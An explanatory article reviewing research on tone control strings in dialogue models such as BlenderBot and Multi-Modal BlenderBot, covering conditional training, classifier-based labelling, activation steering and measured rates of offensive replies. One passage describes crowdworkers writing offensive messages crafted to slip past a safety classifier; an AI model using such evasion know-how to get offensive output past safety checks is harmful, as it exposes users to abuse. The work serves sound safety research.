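# Tone control strings in dialogue models and their effect on offensive replies

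## What a tone control string is and how a model learns to follow it

A tone control string is a word, phrase or special token that a developer adds to a chatbot's input to specify the reply's tone. It can name a single trait, such as "cheerful" or "hostile", or a broad category, such as "positive/neutral". Research papers often use "control token" for the string and "style" for the tone.

The string has an effect only because the model was trained on strings of the same kind. Each training conversation included a string describing the reply a person had given, and the model learned which replies tend to go with which strings. After training, the developer chooses one string and attaches it to every conversation. Researchers at Facebook AI applied this method, called conditional training, to large chatbots in 2020, partly in the hope that a chatbot set to a pleasant tone would also insult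 people less often. Whether it does depends on how well the model follows the string and how closely the tone is related to offence.

### Why a chatbot learns to offend

The Facebook AI experiments build on BlenderBot, a chatbot for open-ended small talk. Roller, Dinan and colleagues released it in several sizes in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). The version relevant here has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An encoder with two neural-network layers processes the conversation so far, and a decoder with 24 layers produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Roller and colleagues pre-trained the model on about 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each paired with the thread above it, and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on four much smaller sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers.

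Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one conversation history and one human reply is

loss = − Σ log p(next token | history, earlier tokens of the reply)

The sum runs over the tokens of the human reply, and p is the probability the model gives each one. The loss is small when the model gives the human reply a high probability, whether or not the reply is polite. If people on Reddit answer a certain kind of remark with an insult one time in six, the average loss is lowest when the model gives insults about a sixth of the probability after such a remark.

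Roller and colleagues measured how much of this behaviour carries over by having 90-million-parameter versions of the model reply to conversations from Reddit and from ConvAI2, a dataset in which crowdworkers get to know each other. They checked the replies with a blocklist and a safety classifier. A blocklist is a fixed list of offensive words, and a reply fails if it contains any of them. A safety classifier is a separate neural network that labels a whole utterance offensive or inoffensive, and the flag rate is the percentage of replies it labels offensive.

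| Who replied | Reddit, blocklist | Reddit, classifier | ConvAI2, blocklist | ConvAI2, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9% | 18.5% | 0.32% | 3.8% |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 4.4% | 17.8% | 0.10% | 12.1% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

The classifier flags the Reddit-only model's replies as offensive almost exactly as often as replies by people on Reddit. In the ConvAI2 conversations, it flags the model's replies about three times as often as the crowdworkers'. Fine-tuning lowers the model's rate considerably because the crowdworkers who wrote the fine-tuning data had instructions to avoid toxic language. The classifier still flags nearly one in ten of the fine-tuned model's replies when the conversation comes from Reddit.

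The blocklist and the classifier give different results for the Reddit-only model. On Reddit conversations, the model uses listed words about a third as often as people do. A study with only a blocklist would have reported a large improvement over human behaviour, but the classifier shows almost none. A blocklist misses insults made of ordinary words and counts harmless uses of the words it contains, as *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) points out.

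The classifier can miss offensive messages. It comes from Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), who in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that an existing classifier would pass as harmless, retrained the classifier on those messages, and repeated the process. The messages that fooled it contained less profanity and relied on figurative language, negation or knowledge of the world. Retraining made the classifier harder to fool, though Roller and colleagues warn that it still makes mistakes. A classifier that judges one utterance at a time will also pass "I agree" when it follows a slur, because the words are harmless alone. A flag rate is therefore an estimate of offence, since the classifier can both miss offensive replies and flag harmless ones.

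### Labelling the bad examples instead of deleting them

The obvious way to reduce offensive replies is to delete offensive text before training. Xu and colleagues describe two methods. One removes a training reply if the classifier flags either the reply or the conversation before it. The other removes everything by an author if the classifier flags more than 12% of that author's posts. The deletion has to include the huge pre-training set, because fine-tuning on clean data does not remove abusive language that a model has already learned from Reddit.

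Deletion has a drawback that comes from the same loss. A model that has never seen an offensive message has had no practice in answering one, and chatbots of this family often copy from their input. Xu and colleagues therefore expected a filtered model to repeat offensive language back to a user who supplied it, and Roller and colleagues make the same objection. (Xu and colleagues also measured filtering against several alternatives, tone strings among them.)

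Conditional training keeps the offensive examples and marks them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Label every reply in the training data with its tone. People can supply the labels, or a classifier can guess them from the text.
2. Add the label to the conversation history that precedes the reply, as though it were one more piece of text.
3. Train the model as before, on the likelihood of each next token of the reply.
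4. When the chatbot is in use, set the label to one fixed value, whatever the user writes.

During training, the label describes a reply that the model has yet to produce, so it works as a hint. Using the hint lowers the model's loss, and this is the only reason the model learns to follow the string. No rule in the program connects the word "cheerful" with cheerful text. In principle an arbitrary symbol would work just as well, although a pre-trained model may learn faster with an English word it already knows.

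What the model learns is a conditional probability, p(reply | history, label), where an ordinary chatbot learns p(reply | history). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(reply | history, label) = p(reply | history) × p(label | reply, history) ÷ p(label | history)

The divisor is the same for every reply the model might give to this history, so the probability of a reply under the string is proportional to p(reply | history), the probability that an untagged model would give the reply, times p(label | reply, history), the probability that the labeller would give it this label. A reply has to score well on both, so the string makes a cheerful reply unlikely if it has nothing to do with the conversation, and a fitting reply unlikely if it is sour.

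The formula also shows the method's limits. The string only reweights replies that the model could already produce. If nearly every plausible answer to a provocation is offensive, and the labeller calls some of those answers positive, the string can do little to prevent an offensive reply. The term p(label | reply, history) describes how the person or program that did the labelling behaves, so the model learns what that labeller would have called cheerful, including any replies it labelled wrongly.

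This description assumes a model that matches its training data exactly. A real network only approximates that data, and it probably does worst on combinations of history and label that were rare in training, such as a warm answer to a vicious message.

### Precursors

The idea is older than BlenderBot. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, wanted a dialogue model to give polite replies, but their conversations came from film scripts that had no politeness labels. They trained a classifier on requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange and used it to score every reply in the scripts. To train the dialogue model, they put the same politeness label before each input and multiplied its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the label inside the network, by the reply's score. When generating new replies, they could choose the score themselves, above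 0.5 for polite replies and below 0.5 for rude ones. Human judges rated the polite setting as significantly more polite, with no loss of dialogue quality.

Niu and Bansal preferred a classifier to a list of polite words because whether "please" is polite depends on its position in the sentence and the words around it. The same reasoning counts against using blocklists to measure offence.

The language model CTRL took its labels from the source of each text. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes placing a "control code" at the start of each training text and training the model to learn p(text | code), so that the code influences even the first word. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives the model's size as 1.6 billion parameters and the number of codes as around 50. According to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, the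 "Wikipedia" code corresponds to English Wikipedia, while "Opinion" and "Thought" correspond to two Reddit forums, one for changing people's views and one for idle reflections. Such labels take almost no work to produce and are rarely wrong about where a text came from, but they describe tone only to the extent that a source has a characteristic tone.

The term "conditional training", and the clearest account of when the method fails, come from work on small talk by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?* They tried to control four properties of a chatbot's replies. The method worked almost perfectly for question-asking. Turning the control from its lowest to its highest setting raised the share of replies with a question mark from 1.40% to 97.72%. The method also worked for how specific or generic the wording was, though over a narrower range. It failed for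 repetition because the training data contained too few repetitive replies. It also failed for relatedness, meaning how closely a reply bears on the partner's last remark, because the model learned only a weak link between that label and its output.

See and colleagues conclude that a model readily learns to follow a label for a property of the reply itself, but has trouble when the property is a relation between the reply and what came before. Tone mostly belongs to the reply itself, since a reader can usually tell that a sentence is gloomy without knowing what it answers. Whether a reply is offensive often depends on what came before it. If the finding carries over to larger models, a control string should control a reply's tone better than it controls whether the reply is offensive in context.

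See and colleagues compared conditional training with weighted decoding, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen words as the model writes, without changing its training. Weighted decoding can force a property into the output, but at high weights it produced nonsense, such as a string of question words with no question. Conditional training nearly always gave well-formed sentences, because the model had learned to write replies that fit both the label and the conversation. However, this method requires retraining the model on labelled examples.

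### A worked example with invented numbers

Invented figures can illustrate how much a tone string could reduce offence under ideal conditions. Suppose people wrote 100 replies, 20 of them negative in tone. Of those 20, 12 (60%) are offensive. Of the other 80, which are positive or neutral, 4 (5%) are offensive.

Of every 100 replies in the data, 16 are offensive, and an untagged model that reproduces the data offends at the same rate. Eighty of the 100 are labelled "positive/neutral", including 4 of the offensive ones. A model that perfectly follows a string set to "positive/neutral" draws only on those 80, so it offends in 5% of its replies.

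Labelling mistakes can raise the model's rate of offensive replies. Suppose the labeller marks 5 of the 20 negative replies as "positive/neutral", and 3 of those 5 are offensive, the same proportion as in the rest of the negative replies. The positive/neutral group now has 85 replies, 7 of them offensive, so the same model, which follows the string perfectly, gives offensive replies 8.2% of the time. Mistakes in the opposite direction do far less harm. If the labeller marks the same share of harmless and offensive positive replies as negative, the positive/neutral group shrinks but its rate of offensive replies stays at 5%.

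Two things therefore limit what a tone string can achieve. The first is label errors, which let offensive replies into the group that the developer wants the model to imitate. A better labeller would reduce these errors. The second is the remaining 5% of replies, which really are positive or neutral in tone but are still offensive, such as a cheerful remark that demeans a group of people. Better tone labelling would not remove these replies, because tone and offence are different properties, even though they often occur together.

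The figures in the example are also averages over all conversations. The share of offensive replies, among both positive and negative replies, might be far below 16% after a friendly message and far above it after a hostile one.

### Image-Chat and its tone categories

The tone labels in the Facebook AI experiments come from Image-Chat (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 202,000 short dialogues, each about a different photograph. For every photograph, the researchers drew two tone labels at random and gave one to each of two crowdworkers, who had to discuss the picture in those tones while keeping the conversation engaging. In one dialogue, the "fearful" speaker hears a noise in the woods, and the "miserable" speaker answers that it is probably a wolf coming to eat them because the fearful one talks too much.

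Assigning styles to speakers at random helps conditional training. Kind remarks tend to get kind answers in ordinary conversation, so a model trained on it gets few examples of unkind replies to kind remarks. In Image-Chat, a sweet speaker is as likely to follow a cruel one as a sweet one, so unusual pairings of history and label are as common as the others.

People can fail to convey the assigned tone. When separate annotators checked part of the data, they found that 83.1% of the utterances clearly fitted the label, so the labels were noisy even before any classifier was applied. Not all of the remaining utterances are errors of the kind in the worked example. Shuster and colleagues did not expect every utterance to show its tone, and a remark that was meant to be "cheerful" but came out "relaxed" stays within the positive category.

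*Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) lists 215 labels in three categories: 81 positive, 36 neutral and 98 negative. The paper gives the total as 217 because two more, "Crude" and a second form of "Earnest", appear in a handful of training examples. The categories come from a catalogue of personality traits on an MIT website and were not designed with offensive language in mind. The negative labels include "cruel", "hateful" and "malicious", but also "shy", "quirky", "wishful" and "unimaginative". "Aggressive", "sarcastic" and "tough" are neutral. A developer who sets the string to "positive/neutral" therefore loses many harmless replies and keeps some that sound confrontational.

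The dataset contains offensive text by design, because people were asked to be cruel or hateful when writing for it. In *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020) ran both automatic measures on the human-written opening remarks in its validation set, across all tones. The safety classifier flagged 35.76% of them, and the blocklist flagged 0.03%. Crowdworkers playing a nasty character evidently do so without swearing. These two numbers don't show how many of the flagged remarks would offend a reader, but a tone experiment on this dataset that relied on the blocklist would have almost nothing to measure.

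## Fine-tuning BlenderBot on 217 tone labels

A tone string can reduce offensive replies only if the model follows it. In September 2020, Smith and colleagues tested whether the 2.7-billion-parameter model behind BlenderBot would follow the tone labels from Image-Chat. Earlier work on conditional training in small talk had controlled four properties of a reply. BlenderBot had to distinguish more than 200 labels, some of them near-synonyms.

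### Labelling text conversations with a classifier

Image-Chat has tone labels, but its speakers are discussing a photograph, and BlenderBot can't process images. Smith and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on Image-Chat with its labels, together with four text-only datasets that had none. The resulting chatbot sometimes talked about a picture that wasn't there. It also followed the labels poorly outside Image-Chat. A tone classifier found the requested label in 16.7% of the chatbot's replies to Image-Chat conversations, but in only 5.7% of its replies to BlendedSkillTalk, a dataset of about 5,000 ordinary text conversations. A variant that looked up an existing reply and used it as a draft did worse on BlendedSkillTalk, at 3.3%.

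The final method uses Image-Chat only to train the classifier. The classifier predicts a tone label for every utterance in the text-only datasets, and the chatbot learns from those predictions. The classifier is the same pre-trained network with an added layer that scores each of the 217 labels. It takes an utterance and the one before it as input, since a remark may be sarcastic only as a reply.

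The text-only datasets were the four that Roller and colleagues had used to fine-tune BlenderBot. In ConvAI2, people get to know each other. In Wizard of Wikipedia, they discuss facts from the encyclopedia. In EmpatheticDialogues, one person describes an emotional situation and the other responds with understanding. BlendedSkillTalk mixes all three activities. In the resulting training examples, 51% of the labels were positive, 20% neutral and 29% negative.

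Nobody had assigned these tones to the speakers, so there were no correct labels to compare the classifier's output with. Smith and colleagues instead checked whether its most common labels suited each dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the classifier labeled 17.5% of utterances "knowledgeable" and 10.1% "scholarly". Its most common label was "sympathetic" for the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues and "curious" for ConvAI2. These results are encouraging, although subject matter may explain part of them. A sentence full of dates could look scholarly in any tone.

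With the change of method, the final chatbots learned from conversations in which people chose their own tone, rather than from Image-Chat, which paired tones at random. This is a drawback for anyone interested in hostile conversations, because people who choose their own tone presumably seldom answer a cruel remark kindly.

### Training with the label missing

Smith and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the chatbot. They added the tone label to the end of the conversation history in every training example for the first version and in a randomly chosen 75% of examples for the second. The third version was trained without labels and served as the baseline.

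The reason for leaving some labels out follows from how a labelled model would have to answer without a label. In principle, it should average over all the tones the reply might have:

p(reply | history) = Σ p(reply | history, label) × p(label | history)

The sum runs over the labels. A model that always receives the label during training is trained on the first factor but not the second, because it never has to infer a suitable tone from the conversation. If the developer later leaves the label out, the model has to do this without training. The 75% model was trained on both tasks.

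*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study that uses artificial grammars, gives essentially this explanation for models trained with labels on their documents. It adds that the harm is small when the prompt contains enough information to infer the missing label. Chat histories probably don't contain enough. A classifier that Smith and colleagues trained to predict the tone of a reply from the previous utterance alone was right 2.1% of the time, against 0.5% by chance.

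They measured the damage with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. On human replies from BlendedSkillTalk, with no label supplied, perplexity was 9.93 for the untagged baseline, 10.15 for the 75% model and 10.29 for the 100% model. So withholding a quarter of the labels removed some of the harm, but the harm was already small, perhaps because all three versions had learned to reply without labels during pre-training on Reddit.

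The harm can be much larger when a model is trained with labels from the start. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text while pre-training models with 1.6 billion parameters. They tested the models on ten tasks without addresses. A model trained only on data with addresses averaged 50.3, against 55.7 for a model trained without them. Leaving the address off a tenth of the data, spread throughout training, raised the average to 56.4, and saving that tenth for the end raised it to 56.7. These are single training runs and the labels concern source, not tone, but the results suggest that a fairly small share of unlabelled examples is enough to prevent the harm.

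The perplexity test also showed that the tone labels contain useful information. When Smith and colleagues gave the 75% model the label that the classifier had assigned to the human reply, its perplexity fell from 10.15 to 9.44. A label guessed from the previous utterance alone raised perplexity to 11.14, so a wrong label made the model worse at predicting the human reply than no label did.

### How often the replies match the label

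To test whether the models followed tone labels, Smith and colleagues had each model answer conversations from BlendedSkillTalk with an assigned label, about 21,500 times in all. A reply counted as correct only if the Image-Chat classifier ranked the requested label first out of 217. They ran the test once with labels requested in proportion to their frequency in training, and once with all labels requested equally often.

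| Label shown in training | Label shown at use | Requested as in training | Requested equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of examples | Yes | 27.8% | 14.0% |
| 75% of examples | Yes | 23.2% | 11.7% |
| 75% of examples | No | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Never | No | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Chance is about 0.5% when all labels are equally likely. The 75% model matches the label more than twenty times as often, so the string clearly works. Withholding labels reduces control somewhat, since the 100% model scores higher in both columns.

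The gap between the two columns arises because the model follows common labels better than rare ones. Across all labels, the correlation between a label's frequency in training and the model's success with it was 0.66. This puts negative tones at a disadvantage, because the 98 negative labels share 29% of the training examples, or about 0.3% each, while the 81 positive labels average about 0.6%. When all labels were requested equally often, the 75% model matched positive labels 14.7% of the time, neutral ones 12.1% and negative ones 9.2%. Smith and colleagues note that showing the rare tones more often in training could help, but they kept the natural proportions so that the data would resemble ordinary conversation.

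The classifier's own accuracy makes it hard to judge how good 11.7% or 23.2% is. On Image-Chat, where the assigned tones are known, it picks the right label for 13.0% of human utterances. When the 75% model answered Image-Chat conversations, with all labels requested equally often, the classifier recognised the requested tone in 17.2% of the model's replies. If these figures are taken at face value, the chatbot expresses tones more clearly than people who were instructed to express them.

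A better explanation is that the chatbot learned its tones from this classifier, so its replies should match the classifier's labels better than human writing does, including where those labels are wrong. Because the same classifier also produces the score, the score measures how well the chatbot matches the classifier and can't show whether a human reader would agree with either.

The score is also biased in the opposite direction, because every near miss counts as a failure. "Articulate" and "eloquent" are separate labels, although the dataset defines both as "well-spoken, expressive". If the requested tone is "cheerful" and the classifier labels the reply "happy", the reply counts as wrong. Such errors don't matter to a developer who wants a pleasant chatbot, but a hostile reply with a positive label is damaging. An accuracy of 13.0% over 217 labels doesn't show how common those replies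 are.

### What people noticed

Smith and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers chat with one of the models and then pick, from five tone labels, the one they thought their partner was trying to convey. The crowdworkers also rated their partner from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Each model had 110 to 130 conversations.

| Model | Right label picked | Empathy | Relevance | Humanness | Engagingness |
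|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% model, with label | 41.3% | 3.93 | 4.03 | 3.86 | 3.87 |
| 75% model, with label | 34.9% | 4.00 | 4.23 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 75% model, no label | 18.2% | 4.12 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| Untagged baseline | 14.2% | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 4.04 |

Random guessing would pick the right label 20% of the time. People did clearly better when the chatbot had a label, and the difference from the models without a label is statistically significant. This is the study's best evidence that readers can notice the string's effect, since it does not depend on the classifier. Still, people picked the wrong label more often than the right one, even for the 100% model.

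The test was also easy. It used ten labels, which Smith and colleagues chose partly because they were very frequent in the training data: "knowledgeable", "sympathetic", "rustic", "appreciative", "youthful", "businesslike", "absentminded", "complex", "emotional" and "casual". The first five are positive. The other five are neutral according to the paper's list of labels, though one caption describes them as "negative". No one rated a chatbot set to a label like "cruel" or "hostile", so the human test didn't measure how well the model follows negative labels.

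Using a tone label made the chatbot seem less human. For the 75% model, the humanness rating fell significantly, from 4.10 without a label to 3.77 with one. Engagingness fell from 4.08 to 4.00, but neither this change nor the differences in empathy and relevance were significant. With standard errors of roughly 0.1 on each rating, the test could easily have missed a small decline. Without a label, the 75% model scored about the same as the untagged baseline on every rating, so a developer can train in the control and leave it off with little effect on these ratings.

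Smith and colleagues don't explain the fall in humanness. One possibility is that a fixed label imposes the same tone on every turn, whether or not it fits. In one of their published examples, a person says how much they love walking their dog, and the chatbot, set to "sympathetic", replies that it is sorry to hear that, which a sympathetic person would say only in response to bad news.

### Steering the model while it writes

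Conditional training requires fine-tuning the whole network on labelled conversations. *Plug and Play Language Models* had introduced a method that avoids this by changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, instead of its parameters. A small classifier estimates from the activations how well the text so far fits the wanted tone. The program then adjusts the activations several times to raise this estimate before it selects the next token.

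Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, write each alteration as

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g ÷ ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(tone | H + ΔH)

H is the stored activations, and ΔH, which starts at zero, is the total change to them. The gradient g is the direction in which the classifier's log-probability for the tone rises fastest. The step size α sets how far to move, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects that distance. A further term keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original model's so that the text stays fluent, but the text still loses fluency if the steps are too many or too large.

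Both methods aim for a reply that is likely in the conversation and likely to be given the target label. Conditional training uses the classifier once, to label the data, whereas steering runs it at every token of every reply. But steering allows gradual control and can push a reply away from a tone as well as towards one, which seems useful for avoiding hostility.

Smith and colleagues compared steering and conditional training on the same base model. With only two tones, those of very positive and very negative film reviews, steering reached 76.7% accuracy and conditional training 82.2%. With the Image-Chat labels, steering reached 1.7% and the 75% model 7.1%. The 75% model scored lower here than in the main test because each reply had to begin with the first three words of a human reply in some other tone. Steering took 45.6 seconds per reply and conditional training took 1.7 seconds.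 Steering's 1.7% accuracy came from generating ten replies and keeping the one the classifier scored highest. Without that selection, its accuracy was 0.7%.

Madotto and colleagues had better results with six broad targets, including positive, negative and sport, but found the method just as impractical for live chat because it took 148.5 seconds per token. To fix this, they generated steered replies in advance and trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to imitate them. This in effect moved the control back into training and cut the time to 0.123 seconds per token.

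Their results also suggest how much a classifier can overrate replies that were steered using it. The classifier used for steering accepted 96.5% of the adapters' replies, while a separate classifier, trained on other data, accepted 70.0%. Smith and colleagues used no second classifier, so their label-following scores may be too high for the same reason, though the size of the error could be quite different.

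Conditional training sometimes does worse than weighted decoding, which adjusts word probabilities as the model writes. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on an assistant whose replies had to convey fixed facts, such as a restaurant's name and city. Conditional training scored 99.9% for using first-person pronouns and 70.0% for formality, which has telltale words like "please", but only 17.5% for positive sentiment and 7.5% for negative. Weighted decoding scored 65.0% and 25.0% on sentiment.

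But the classifier that marked those replies had also guided the weighted decoding. The advantage disappeared when people rated, from 1 to 5, how well the replies fitted the requested tone. On positive sentiment, conditional training scored 3.48 and weighted decoding 3.42. On negative sentiment, they scored 2.78 and 2.86. Forty rated replies per tone are too few to show which method is better, but the ratings suggest that neither was good at negative sentiment, which was also BlenderBot's weakest tone.

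### No measure of offence

Smith and colleagues did not measure how offensive the replies were. They mention less toxic replies as one possible use of tone control, but they ran neither a blocklist nor a safety classifier on the output. They otherwise raise the subject only in a note to their sample of generated replies, where they report removing five of the conversations first drawn at random because the conversation or the replies contained potentially offensive content. They do not give the tone labels involved.

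The remaining samples show that negative labels can produce mild replies in friendly small talk. Set to "contemptible", the chatbot tells someone who speaks only English that it moved to America at 14 and never looked back. Set to "angry", it congratulates an English student and admits to being bad at English. Some labels have a harsher effect. Set to "resentful", the chatbot tells a loving step-parent that it dislikes its husband's child. The samples don't establish how often negative labels produce hostile replies, and they make the model look milder than it was because the offensive cases were removed.

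A later project with the same tone classifier did measure offence. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) studied how BlenderBot 2.0, a successor model, changed its tone when people mentioned their identity, for instance by offering condolences to a woman who said she was hard of hearing. They used the tone classifier to mark each reply as more or less biased in this sense, trained the model with those marks as control strings, and set the string to the less biased value. The variation in tone between groups fell by 24%, and the variation in sympathy fell by more than half, but a safety classifier flagged slightly more of the new model's replies as offensive. The string stood for even treatment rather than a pleasant tone, so the result does not apply directly to the tone labels, but it is a case in which a model followed its string and offence did not fall.

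## "Positive/neutral" and "negative" strings in Multi-Modal BlenderBot

The tone-label experiments of September 2020 showed that BlenderBot follows a tone string, but did not show whether the string changes how often it offends. Shuster and colleagues measured this a month later with Multi-Modal BlenderBot, a version of the chatbot that can discuss photographs. They replaced most of the exact tone labels with two broad strings, "positive/neutral" and "negative". A safety classifier flagged 16.88% of the chatbot's opening remarks about photos under "positive/neutral" and 67.20% under "negative". The gap was smaller when the chatbot replied to a person's negative message.

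### Giving BlenderBot photographs

The earlier experiments relied on a classifier to predict the tone of text conversations, because BlenderBot couldn't process the photos in Image-Chat. Shuster and colleagues adapted BlenderBot to take photos as input. An existing object-recognition network turns each photo into 100 lists of 2,048 numbers. An added layer converts these lists to the size of BlenderBot's word embeddings, and the encoder processes them together with the conversation's words. The researchers trained this layer and all of BlenderBot, first on photo captions and Reddit comments, then on Image-Chat and the four text datasets used to fine-tune the original chatbot.

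Each Image-Chat example could now keep its original label, the tone a crowdworker had to convey. The text conversations had no tone label, so the model learned to use the string only when discussing photos. All the flag rates that Shuster and colleagues report for this model come from such discussions.

Negative tones are also much more common in this training data, making up about 46% of Image-Chat's labels compared with 29% in the text conversations. BlenderBot's control of negative tones was probably weaker because it had fewer examples of them, which should be much less of a problem for Multi-Modal BlenderBot.

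### Replacing the exact label

A model trained on Image-Chat's labels needs a label whenever it discusses a photo, because every photo in its training data had one. The label then affects every remark. Given the label "playful" and a photo of a fountain, the model replies that it would love to climb the sculpture and play in the water. Shuster and colleagues thought that a playful response to every photo would seem contrived. Crowdworkers in the earlier text experiments had similarly rated the chatbot as less human when it had a fixed label.

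Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a version with vaguer labels. For 75% of the training images, they replaced the exact label with "positive/neutral" if it came from the positive or neutral list, and with "negative" if it came from the negative list. The other 25% kept their exact labels. In use, the operator sets the string to "positive/neutral" for every photo, aiming for replies that are unlikely to be negative and have no strong tone.

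If the model learned this data perfectly, its replies would follow

p(reply | history, "positive/neutral") = average of p(reply | history, label) over the 117 positive and neutral labels

where the history includes the photo. This is a plain average because the labels in Image-Chat do not depend on the photo or on the previous speaker's tone. The flag rate under "positive/neutral" should therefore be close to the average flag rate of its 117 labels. The same reasoning applies to "negative", whose 98 labels include "shy" and "wishful" as well as "cruel". The match can only be rough, because the chatbot searches for a highly probable reply instead of drawing one at random.

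Each broad string also appears with far more training examples than an exact label. Image-Chat has about 356,000 training utterances, or roughly 1,650 per exact label. When the broad strings replace the exact labels, "negative" alone accompanies about 120,000 utterances.

### A second string for gendered words

Shuster and colleagues also worried about gender bias. The model might misgender a person in a photo, and the text datasets contain biases that it could pick up. They addressed this with a gendered-word control, which works like a tone string. A program checks whether each training reply contains male or female words and adds a string stating the result to the model's input. When the chatbot is in use, the operator always sets this string to "none".

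The control worked as labeled, cutting the share of replies with male words in ConvAI2 conversations from 6.25% to 0.65% and the share with female words from 3.90% to 0.85%.

In the combined model, the operator puts both strings in one input, setting the tone to "positive/neutral" and gendered words to "none". Its replies contained gendered words almost as rarely as those of the model with gendered-word control alone (0.75% and 0.90%), so adding the tone string did not weaken gendered-word control. There were four versions of the chatbot, trained with either exact labels or mostly broad strings, and with or without gendered-word control.

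### Opening remarks about a photo

To measure offence, Shuster and colleagues gave each model one fixed tone string and had it comment on the photos in Image-Chat's validation set, which has 5,000 photos according to the dataset paper by Shuster and colleagues. The model wrote the first comment on each photo, so it had only the photo and its control strings to work from. The table gives the flag rates. The first four rows come from the models trained with exact labels, and the last two from the models trained mostly with broad strings.

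| Tone string at use | No gendered-word control | With gendered-word control |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 3.34% | 2.64% |
| Relaxed | 16.86% | 7.30% |
| Angry | 79.46% | 77.46% |
| Cruel | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| Positive/neutral | 16.88% | 9.82% |
| Negative | 67.20% | 71.96% |

The string has a large effect on how often the classifier flags replies. The rates for the broad strings also fit the averaging argument. The classifier flags fewer replies generated with "negative" than with "angry" or "cruel", as expected if "negative" also stands for dozens of milder tones.

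The same averaging also means that the classifier flags remarks under "positive/neutral" five times as often as remarks under "cheerful". An operator who cared only about the flag rate would do better to keep the exact-label model and use "cheerful" for every reply, but Shuster and colleagues chose the broad string because they wanted less mannered replies. Even a positive label doesn't guarantee a low rate, since the classifier flags remarks under "relaxed" at least as often as those under "positive/neutral".

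These figures don't show how much adding a string reduces offence, because the experiment has no untagged baseline. The 50-point gap between "positive/neutral" and "negative" is the distance between two settings, and nobody who wants a polite chatbot would choose "negative". (Xu and colleagues did compare tone strings with a model that had none, in a separate experiment.)

The crowdworkers' opening remarks, which covered all the tones, were flagged 35.76% of the time. As a rough guess, a model without a string that reproduced this mixture of tones would have about the same flag rate. Averaging Multi-Modal BlenderBot's rates with the two strings, weighted by the number of labels each string covers (117 and 98), gives a similar figure of 39.8%. Compared with either figure, "positive/neutral" would cut the flag rate by more than half.

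But that reduction would be relative to a model trained on replies from people who had been asked to be nasty. Shuster and colleagues list Image-Chat's negative tones among the reasons their model might offend. The string may therefore mostly be correcting a problem that this dataset introduced.

A developer could instead delete the replies with negative labels. More than half of the replies to negative messages in Image-Chat have a positive or neutral label, so the model would still train on good answers to negative messages. This weakens the usual objection to deletion, which is that the model gets no practice in answering unpleasant messages. Shuster and colleagues did not test deletion, so their results can't show whether the string is better.

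The rate of 16.88% also looks high for a model set to a pleasant or neutral tone. It is close to the 16.5% that Xu and colleagues report for people on Reddit. Either the model is that offensive when it comments on photos, or the classifier often misjudges such comments.

There is good reason to doubt the classifier's results, since its input is only the text, without the photo. "What an ugly old thing" is harmless about a lamp and insulting about a person, but the classifier labels it the same way in both cases. It can therefore flag harmless remarks and miss offensive ones. Shuster and colleagues did not have people judge whether the remarks were offensive, so how often it makes either error is unknown.

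### Answering a positive or a negative message

An operator can control the chatbot's tone but not the user's. Shuster and colleagues tested whether the user's tone matters by having the models write the second turn of each conversation, in reply to a crowdworker's remark about the photo. They split the results by the tone the crowdworker had to convey.

| Tone string at use | After a positive message | After a negative message | After positive, with gendered-word control | After negative, with gendered-word control |
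|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2.41% | 3.81% | 1.50% | 3.19% |
| Relaxed | 3.87% | 6.47% | 2.55% | 4.43% |
| Angry | 67.07% | 62.62% | 53.90% | 51.64% |
| Cruel | 77.57% | 73.67% | 58.28% | 57.00% |
| Positive/neutral | 7.00% | 12.98% | 4.56% | 8.86% |
| Negative | 30.96% | 31.05% | 25.86% | 25.42% |

The paper calls the first group of messages positive, but the group seems to include neutral ones too. The group's percentages fit a total of about 2,740 of the 5,000 conversations, which matches the combined share of positive and neutral labels.

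When the string is "positive/neutral", the flag rate nearly doubles after a negative message, from 7.00% to 12.98%. It rises by a similar factor in the combined model, from 4.56% to 8.86%. Each group has more than 2,000 conversations, so chance variation between conversations is unlikely to explain these increases. The figures support Shuster and colleagues' conclusion that the model is less safe in negative conversations even when its own string is positive.

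The "negative" string shows no such effect, with rates of 30.96% and 31.05%. As a result, the classifier flags replies under "negative" 4.4 times as often as replies under "positive/neutral" after a positive message, but only 2.4 times as often after a negative one. Under "angry" and "cruel", the rate is slightly lower after a negative message, which the paper doesn't explain.

Image-Chat pairs tones at random, so it contains tens of thousands of positive or neutral replies to negative messages. A shortage of training examples therefore probably doesn't explain why "positive/neutral" works less well after a negative message.

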